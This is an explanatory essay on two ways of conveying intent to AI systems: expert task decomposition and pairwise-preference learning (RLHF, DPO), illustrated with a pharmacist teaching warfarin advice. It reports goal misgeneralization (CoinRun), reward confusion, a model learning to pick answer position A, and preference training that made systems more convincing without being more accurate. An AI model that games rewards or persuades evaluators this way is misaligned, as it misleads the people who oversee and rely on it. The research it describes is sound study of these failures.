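# Task decomposition by experts and pairwise preferences as ways of conveying intent to AI systems

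## What it means to pass intent to a model

Task decomposition and pairwise preferences are two ways for a person to convey intent to an AI model. Intent is what the person wants the model to do, including in cases they have not mentioned. In task decomposition, an expert divides a task into named parts, such as concepts to recognize, intermediate results to reach, criteria to satisfy or lessons to work through in order. In a pairwise preference, a person picks the better of two outputs without giving a reason. A channel is a form of input that conveys intent to the model.

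Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft (2017) argued for decomposition in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, under the name of machine teaching, the study and practice of helping a person who knows a subject teach it to a learning system. They imagined a teacher who labels web pages as about gardening or not, counts botanical gardens as gardening, and later changes her mind. If she used a single label for the whole concept, she must go back over every page, but if she split it into sub-concepts, she only has to change one relation between them. They claimed that this helped the teacher, and said outright that the extra labels did nothing for the learning algorithm. In the same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video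 clips a second or two long.

Anyone with a few hours of an expert's time has to decide whether to use them on task decomposition, pairwise preferences, or both. The decision depends on which method conveys more of the intent per hour, and which produces a model that still behaves well on questions nobody thought to train it on.

### One intent in four forms

Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants a model to answer patients' questions about drug interactions. A patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a patient guide from Britain's National Health Service, advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because it raises the chance of bleeding. The guide says paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but more than four 500 mg tablets a day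 for longer than a few days may slow clotting further. A wrong answer can harm the patient. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, in which those who also took NSAIDs, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, had roughly double the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding.

The pharmacist could convey all this by comparing answers. The model drafts one answer that advises against ibuprofen and suggests low-dose paracetamol, and another that says ibuprofen is fine with food. The pharmacist picks the first, and the system stores only that choice. The record would be the same if the pharmacist had chosen that answer for its length or tone.

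The pharmacist could also write out the full answer as an example for the AI to imitate. This takes minutes instead of seconds and supplies both content and wording, but it leaves open which parts of the answer matter. For instance, it doesn't show whether the answer would still be right without the remark about dose, or whether every answer must mention paracetamol or only answers about pain.

A list of criteria settles some of that:

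- advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed (essential)
- recommends no other NSAID in its place, aspirin included (essential)
- names paracetamol, with the caution about dose and duration (important)
- tells the patient to check any other new medicine before starting it (useful)

Adding weights to such a list makes it a rubric, which another model can use to score answers. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), a study of language models that review prescriptions, clinical pharmacists extracted the key points from reference answers and turned them into predefined scoring rubrics for automated evaluation. The study did not test whether the lists conveyed more than another format would have.

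The pharmacist might also divide the work into subgoals: find out everything the patient takes, check each pair of drugs for an interaction, judge how serious it is, and only then write advice. Lessons would put these in a teaching order. A first stage might contain only questions that name two drugs, and the model would pass when it classified nearly all of them correctly. A later stage would add patients who write "my heart pills", and the model would pass by asking which pills they mean.

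### Some terms

A policy is the model's rule for choosing what to do or say. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the notation π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For the pharmacist's model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

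In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. No such score exists for advice about warfarin, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to pairwise choices, using a formula that the next section explains. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, spent three to five seconds on the average pair, and judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

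A demonstration is an example of the desired behavior for the learner to imitate, like the pharmacist's written answer. It needs no reward model, but someone has to be able to perform the task. Comparisons don't require this, and Christiano and colleagues used them to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Zhang and colleagues use the analogy of a coach whose comments help an athlete do what the coach cannot.

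A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike those in training. The NHS list of medicines that can affect warfarin includes miconazole gel, a treatment for thrush. If every training question concerned tablets, a question about the gel is out of distribution. A model that had learned the rule "tablets interact, gels don't" would have made no mistakes in training but would get this question wrong.

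### Where intent gets lost

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the objective the designers have in mind, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system then does. When the objective used to build the system is learned from a person's input, intent can be lost at three points: the person may leave something out, the learner may infer the wrong objective from the input, or the policy may learn the wrong goal even though the reward is right.

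The pharmacist's criteria don't cover patients who have already been taking ibuprofen with warfarin for a week, though such patients are common. *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* cites a South Korean cohort of 2,283 patients with major bleeding on newer anticoagulants, 66% of whom had taken a drug known to interact, despite the standard advice to avoid NSAIDs completely. People leave things out for ordinary reasons, one of which is that they don't have their criteria ready. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes participants who needed criteria to grade outputs but also had to grade outputs to find their criteria.

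Comparisons do not avoid this problem, because a judge can only prefer what looks better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. The report classifies this as "goal misspecification", where the goal people supply is an imperfect stand-in for the one they intended.

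A reward model can infer the wrong intent even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose every answer the pharmacist preferred happened to include "ask your doctor". A reward model may learn to reward the phrase instead of the pharmacology, and a policy trained on its scores will add the phrase to everything. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call this reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. It occurs when the true reward depends on one feature, but a second feature accompanies it throughout the data and the reward model rewards the second. In some of their small grid worlds, an agent has to carry a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples as the agent walks and settles when it stops. Runs that end at the goal therefore also end with still water, and a reward model can end up rewarding still water, which the agent can get by stopping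 anywhere.

The standard example of the third loss is an agent trained on a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

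Nothing was wrong with the reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The coin did have some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

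Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new environment, but it earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or flails. The distinction matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order, it kept following, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

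Language models can fail in the same way. In the training set of *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option was in position A, so the reward was right on the training data, but the model learned to choose position A. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is correct, the model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the human, here the pharmacist, would give. These labels differ exactly when the pharmacist would be mistaken.

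It is only partly possible to predict which goal an agent will learn. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch colored shapes in small mazes, tested each on 276 new pairings of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than color. They also found that goals learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, and that swapping the stages could change what the agent ended up pursuing. Nobody has shown that this carries over from toy mazes to anything like the pharmacist's model, but if it does, the order of training could affect which goal the model learns.

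More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A few questions about gels and herbal remedies might do the same for the pharmacist, if somebody realizes that the form of the medicine needs to vary. Shah and colleagues regard knowing what to vary as the core difficulty. They also concede that researchers built many of the known examples to display the failure, so the examples are little help in estimating how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

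Outside such constructed cases, it can be hard to tell which loss has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps training included few such questions and the model had learned to "be informative", which would be goal misgeneralization. But the labelers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself would be at fault. The researchers do not decide between the two explanations.

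### What a comparison of the two channels mixes together

One way to compare the two methods is to teach one model by decomposition and another by preferences, then see which does better. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) did something close to this in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, using Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The user first defined simpler behaviors, such as steadying the descent, and then demonstrated landings by choosing among them. With 15 minutes of demonstrations, all three training runs produced a policy that landed in over 90% of episodes, while one run in three succeeded with 15 minutes of ordinary comparisons.

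The matched 15 minutes leave out about an hour more spent defining the simpler behaviors. The user of the staged system could also steer the craft into informative situations, while the user giving comparisons had to judge whatever the policy produced, which in the failed runs was mostly hovering. The staged system learned its final policy from comparisons too, between the behavior the user chose at each step and those the user passed over. The experiment shows that the staged system as a whole worked better in one game, but not how much of the benefit came from breaking the task into simpler behaviors.

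Nearly every comparison of the channels has this problem. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify human feedback along nine dimensions. In their scheme, a pairwise preference and a written rule differ on at least three: whether the person evaluates or describes, whether the feedback concerns a whole output or one feature, and whether it refers to behavior the person has seen. Four differences matter most for the pharmacist.

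One distinction is between structured and holistic input. A pharmacist can write a criterion that covers only the advice about dose, while a preference between two answers combines dose, tone and length into one judgment. But the pharmacist could also compare two answers on dose alone, so comparisons don't have to be holistic.

Another difference is who gives the input. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for a language model's answers. One dietitian asked for breakfast cereals with under 20% of the daily value of added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and headings. The study was small and trained no model on the criteria, but it shows that if a rubric written by pharmacists outperforms pairwise preferences from hired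 contractors, the reason may be the pharmacists' expertise rather than the use of a rubric.

Criteria and preferences also differ in timing, since people can write criteria before the model has produced anything, whereas preferences are reactions to outputs. Criteria written in advance can cover the thrush gel before any patient asks about it. People reacting to outputs catch faults that nobody foresaw, but only in the outputs they look at. Szymanski and colleagues had groups of people write criteria before and after seeing answers. After seeing the answers, the groups wrote more similar criteria, all about features in front of them.

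The last difference is between words and labels. The instruction "Recommend no other NSAID" can draw on what a language model already knows about NSAIDs, so it may rule out naproxen even though the pharmacist never mentioned it. A click can't draw on that knowledge. Decomposition doesn't require words, though. Rahtz and colleagues defined each target state with about 400 labeled examples. Words also don't guarantee that a model will do what was intended. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknowns to ask the user about. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied with a question about the value of 6.

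A fair test would change one of these at a time. To vary only structure, the same pharmacists could compare whole answers in one condition and compare them criterion by criterion in another, starting from the same model and working the same number of hours, including the time spent devising the criteria. Lay judges could then replace the pharmacists, with the format unchanged. Other conditions could compare criteria written before seeing any answers with criteria written after, and a rule stated in a sentence with the same rule conveyed by labeled examples. The test would give every resulting model the same questions, some similar to those in training and some deliberately different, like the one about the gel.

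## What a pairwise preference tells the learner

The system stores only the pharmacist's choices, so the learner has to infer the rest of the intent from many of them. The usual method is to fit a reward model to the choices and train a policy on its scores.

### From choices to a policy

Christiano and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly in small problems or with hand-chosen features.

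The current policy produces two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same prompt x, and a person chooses between them. Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair.

The next step fits a reward model r to the choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the probability of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

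P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher wins 95%. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game in the same way.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

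L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the chosen output, y_l is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all the pairs. A pair that the model orders correctly by a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a pair it orders wrongly by the same gap adds about 3.05. The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Since people do sometimes click the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

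The last step trains the policy to earn a high predicted reward. For language models, this training usually maximizes E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

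Developers can then repeat the cycle with comparisons of the new policy's outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did this for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), although most of their comparisons came from earlier models. Their 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because InstructGPT had learned from the demonstrations too.

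Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to the penalized objective. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the policy:

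L_DPO = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the policy currently orders wrongly. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods they tested. DPO simplifies training but adds no information to the pharmacist's choices.

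### The first results

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a set of simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each task, and the agents nearly matched others that had access to the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and saw no clear way to write a reward for the backflip by hand.

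"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared human judges with the true reward and with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, but not with an expert who had divided the task into parts. On the robot tasks, human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except in a task with a walking robot called Ant, where people did significantly better. This was probably because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The judges had therefore received part of the intent in words, and they passed it on to the learner through their comparisons.

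### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two outcomes, so even a perfect judge supplies at most 1 bit per pair. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives this as a reason to ask for ratings instead. A rating of "bad", "neutral" or "good" can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A comparison carries less than 1 bit if the learner can already predict the outcome better than chance. If one answer has a 90% chance of winning and the learner knows this, a perfect judgment adds only 0.47 bits on average.

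Mistakes reduce the information further. If a label matches the intent with probability p, and both answers were equally likely to be the better one, the label carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.73, the rate that Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1, this is about 0.16. A judge who is right almost three times in four supplies less than a sixth of the information that a perfect judge would.

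Suppose 100 features of an answer might matter to the pharmacist, such as whether it names a dose, mentions bleeding or runs to more than a page, but only 5 do. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 features from 100, so identifying the right set takes log₂ 75,287,520, or about 26.2 bits. The learner would need at least 27 perfect comparisons, or about 165 with labels that are right 73% of the time, to identify the five features that the pharmacist could name in a sentence.

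Those numbers are minimums, because they assume each comparison divides the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. Randomly chosen pairs rarely do, and comparing two answers that are alike in all five features gives the learner no information about which features matter. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had a robot estimate how much each possible question would improve its next action, and ask only when the benefit passed a threshold. In a driving simulation, this method scored higher with fewer questions than the two alternatives they tested. But Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

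The pharmacist's sentence conveys 26.2 bits only if the learner understands the names as the pharmacist does. If each of the five names could equally well refer to either of two features, 5 bits remain unresolved and the sentence conveys about 21. If the learner doesn't know what an NSAID is, the word conveys nothing until the pharmacist teaches it, perhaps with hundreds of labeled examples. The calculation leaves out this teaching. It also covers only which features matter, not how much each one counts.

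### How often experts agree

Studies of agreement between experts give some idea of whether 73% is realistic. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare pieces of work from their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Three experts choosing at random would agree 50% of the time and be unanimous on 25% of pairs.

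If two judges make independent mistakes, and each matches the intent with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 71% implies that each is right about 82% of the time. Such a label carries about 0.33 bits, so finding the pharmacist's five features would take about 80 comparisons instead of 165. This conversion is rough because judges who share a bias can agree and both be wrong, and experts who disagree may want different things, in which case there is no single intent to recover.

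How hard a pair is to judge also matters. Lv and colleagues kept only pairs of strong reports, reasoning that an obvious choice teaches less. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so choices may become noisier as models improve. A later section covers whether human error changes which channel works better.

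People may agree more when they judge one answer at a time. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers to clinical questions were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two of the five models were right less than 17% of the time, and raters who mostly say "wrong" will often agree anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.61. The same correction gives about 0.43 for the research reports, if raters favored neither position in the pair. But the tasks were very different, and whether an answer is correct is a narrower question than which of two reports is better.

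Hired judges also may not share experts' standards, even when the experts agree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their contractors picked the best of four outputs, where guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the contractors only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries.

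### What more comparisons cannot settle

More labels can average out random mistakes, but even an unlimited number would leave some questions open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

The simplest case is adding a constant to every score for a prompt, which leaves the comparisons between answers unchanged. Suppose both answers to the warfarin question recommend ibuprofen, and the pharmacist picks the one with the lower dose. Scores of 9 and 8 explain this choice as well as scores of −8 and −9. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the constant doesn't change the best policy, which depends only on the relative scores of the answers to each prompt. But the constant does matter to a hospital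 that wants to block any answer with a score below zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, developers should test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training, and on the behavior it produces, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

Comparisons may also reveal the order of the answers without the distances between them. Suppose the pharmacist always prefers correct, specific advice to "ask your doctor", and always prefers "ask your doctor" to dangerous advice. This ranking doesn't determine how much risk of dangerous advice a model that is sometimes wrong should accept in order to give specific advice. Inconsistent judges can be more informative. Skalse and colleagues show that if people err more often on close calls, in the way described by the Bradley-Terry model, how often they choose each answer reveals the size of the gap. This depends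 on people making exactly that pattern of mistakes, and on having enough judgments to measure the frequencies.

Comparisons of whole conversations don't show when the model earned its reward. One reward function might add reward as soon as the model asks which medicines the patient takes, then subtract the same amount, adjusted for the delay, when the conversation ends. Another might do neither but be otherwise identical. Each conversation has the same total under both functions, so comparing complete conversations can't distinguish them. This change to the reward is an example of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In theory, comparing fragments of every length, including single steps, would remove the ambiguity.

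A more serious gap is that the comparisons don't settle the reward of outputs that nobody has compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If the pharmacist has only judged answers about tablets, the score of an answer about thrush gel depends on how the reward model generalizes. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about moving a learned reward to a new environment, where the data provide no guarantees if the agent can reach very different situations.

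Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured this gap with a quantity they call connectivity, which is roughly how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter in the test. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82% of the test preferences. Two models trained mainly on safety comparisons predicted 74% and 75%, with much lower connectivity to the test. The fourth predicted 78%, with higher connectivity than those two but smaller gaps between its scores. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the percentages measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

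Reward confusion is a similar problem. Suppose two features, f and g, are equal in every answer compared, and the reward is a·f + b·g. The choices then depend only on a + b, so the learner cannot tell a from b. In a linear reward model, Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity is then zero, and their bound on the error becomes infinite. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because the learner needs pairs in which f and g change by different amounts from one answer to the other.

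Real datasets contain features that partly overlap in this way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 30,823 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots, and HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. Three AI graders gave different estimates of how often answers agreed with the user inappropriately, from 31% to 42%, but all three found the preferred answers more agreeable than the rejected ones in every dataset. People may have liked being agreed with, or the agreeable answers may have been better in other ways. The choices alone don't show which. A later section describes robots trained on rewards based on the wrong feature.

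Finally, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong, for instance if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues proved that in such cases training finds the closest preferences that a set of scores can express. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model and 6.6 when they didn't. They warn that preferences may not fit the model when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which is a natural way for an expert to produce pairs.

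### Why ask for preferences anyway

The bit calculation favored naming features on the assumption that the pharmacist could name them. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words. A pharmacist might see at once that an answer would frighten a patient into stopping warfarin, yet not be able to say which phrase would do it. A list of criteria would then omit the problem, but a choice between two answers could still convey it.

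People can recognize behavior they cannot demonstrate, as with the backflip. Christiano and colleagues' results in Enduro, a racing game, suggest that judges can also supply guidance nobody wrote into the reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the game's score. The judges tended to favor any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score by a standard method. This knowledge may not have been tacit, though, since the judges might well have stated the rule if asked.

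Comparisons can also be collected throughout training, so that judges see the current policy's outputs and can catch mistakes that earlier comparisons missed. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the feedback at the start, using simulated judges, the comparisons captured only part of the reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

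Researchers disagree about whether comparing is the easiest kind of judgment. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. But Kharyal and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues (2024) in which people found rating less effort than comparing. Comparing has a clearer advantage over doing the task. In GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess work that took 404 minutes to produce. Even so, 109 minutes is a long time to spend on a choice that carries at most 1 bit of information. Patwardhan and colleagues also had the GDPval graders write detailed reasons for their choices, but a reward model trained only on the choices would not be trained on those reasons.

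## Teaching by concepts and lessons

Machine teaching lets an expert supply the reasons that a comparison leaves out of the training data. Simard and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a label to every example, so "this page is about gardening" is a concept. A feature is a concept that assigns a number, such as how often words from a list of plants appear on the page. The expert supplies features, labeled examples, and a schema, which is a set of relations between concepts, such as "every page about tennis is also about sport". The expert can also build a complex concept out of simpler ones, each with its own features and examples.

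### Repairing a model by editing it

In the gardening example, the teacher could train one model to recognize pages about botanical gardens and another to recognize pages about bonsai, and use both as features of the gardening model. The schema records that botanical gardens count as gardening, and changing that relation later takes the same effort whether she has labeled fifty pages or fifty thousand. But this works only because she made botanical gardens a separate concept. If she had divided gardening into flowers and vegetables instead, she would still have to relabel pages.

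The teacher works in a loop. She looks for a page that the model gets wrong, adds it to the training set with the right label, and retrains. If the retrained model fits every label, she looks for another mistake. If it doesn't, either a label is wrong or the model has no feature that separates the pages it confuses, a problem Simard and colleagues call feature blindness. She then corrects the label, adds a feature, trains a new sub-concept or changes the schema. The pharmacist might notice that the model treats "I started ibuprofen last week" the same as "can I take ibuprofen?", and add a concept for patients who are already taking both drugs.

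Finding the mistakes is difficult. Simard and colleagues left the question of how to do it well outside their proposal's scope, but they did suggest searching by concept instead of sampling at random. For example, someone teaching a model to recognize recipes might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects, which a random sample would rarely contain.

They also argued that people can judge which features will still work on new data. In one training set, the word "the" might predict recipes better than the word "recipe", but a teacher would choose "recipe". Similarly, the pharmacist wouldn't pick "ask your doctor" as the sign of a correct answer, even if every preferred answer contained it. Simard and colleagues called features chosen this way immune to over-training, but this applies only to the choice of features, because the model still learns each feature's weight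 from the labels.

Their paper set out a position and reported no experiment, but Microsoft used the ideas in products, including Language Understanding, a tool that uses a short text to identify what a user wants. Its customers included UPS and Progressive Insurance, according to Microsoft's *Machine teaching*. Simard and colleagues didn't recommend machine teaching where labels are practically unlimited, as in speech recognition or predicting clicks. But they thought no model could learn to write a play as good as Shakespeare's from pairs of inputs and outputs, because it would need too many pairs. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word, have since made much more progress with such pairs than this argument would suggest.

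### Concept networks

Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, applied decomposition to reinforcement learning. They worked at Bonsai, a startup in Berkeley, California. A concept network combines separately built parts:

- A control concept produces actions. It can be a trained policy or an ordinary program.
- A selector concept chooses which of the concepts below it acts next.
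- A transformation concept converts information into a more useful form, for instance by turning a camera image into the name of an object.

Once a selector has chosen a control concept, that concept runs for many steps before the selector chooses again. A task that takes the robot 150 steps might require only a handful of choices, so the selector has an easy problem to learn. Each trained control concept also has its own reward, so the reward for lifting an object doesn't need to account for what happens to the object afterwards.

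A validity region is the set of states in which the designers allow a control concept to run. The concept stops when it has finished its part, when the whole task is complete, or when the state leaves the region. If a selector chooses the concept outside its region, the concept does nothing, and the selector learns not to choose it there. The region limit ends unproductive attempts early during training, and after deployment it keeps the concept from running in situations where nobody knows how it will behave. The designers can also make the region smaller for deployment than for training, as a safety margin.

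In the pharmacist's model, a skill that gives advice about tablets could have a validity region that covers only tablets. A question about thrush gel would then go to another skill or to a person. But somebody has to realize that the region should depend on the form of the medicine. A region that covered any question from a patient on warfarin would include the question about the gel.

Gudimella and colleagues don't describe any test of validity regions in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that a concept network can't complete a task if it reaches a situation that none of its concepts can handle. A later section covers this kind of failure. They also acknowledge that the concepts can't adjust to one another because each trains separately.

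### The 45-fold saving

Gudimella and colleagues tested a concept network on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a rectangular block and stack it on a cube. The positions of both objects varied by up to 10 cm in each direction. The designers first planned four skills: reaching the block, grasping it, moving to the cube, and stacking. Their training algorithm had difficulty learning to grasp, so they split grasping into orienting the hand and lifting the block. The finished network completed all 500 test episodes.

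They reported that the network needed 45 times fewer interactions with the environment than the best earlier method, by Popov and colleagues. The ratio is about 1,000,000 samples, or simulation steps, divided by 22,000. But the 22,000 samples trained only the top selector, after the skills below it had finished training.

| Part | Method | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the block and to the cube | Standard formulas for arm movement | None |
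| Orienting the hand | Reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 million |
| Lifting the block | Reinforcement learning | One run failed to converge within 7.5 million |
| Stacking | Reinforcement learning | 2 to 3 million |
| Top selector | Reinforcement learning | 22,000 |
| Popov and colleagues' single policy | Reinforcement learning, starting from states that pretrained skills had reached | About 1 million, plus the pretrained skills |

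Orienting and stacking together took 4 to 6 million samples, about 180 to 270 times as many as the selector. The earlier method's figure also leaves out the training of its pretrained skills, so the ratio compares two ways of combining existing skills. That saving could matter to a company that uses the same skills in many tasks, but the experiment covered only one task.

Neither figure includes the time the designers needed to write a reward and stopping conditions for each learned skill and decide what information it received. In the lifting skill, for example, they ended the attempt if the block moved too far sideways, to encourage a straight lift. This made the skill harder to learn, and Gudimella and colleagues thought better stopping conditions and rewards would have sped up training.

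### What became of Bonsai

Microsoft acquired Bonsai and offered its technology as Project Bonsai, a service for building industrial control systems. Microsoft said that experts with no background in AI could break down their expertise into steps and tasks, specify the outcomes they wanted, and supervise AI agents while the agents practiced in simulation.

In February 2023, *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) relayed a report that Microsoft had cut its "industrial metaverse" team, known internally as Project Bonsai. Binance (2023), citing Foresight News, reported that support for the platform ended on October 19, 2023. *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener) reported that Microsoft was also closing AirSim, a simulator in the same program. None of these reports attributes the closure to poor results from machine teaching, so the closure is weak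 evidence about whether the method works.

### Why chosen examples can teach faster

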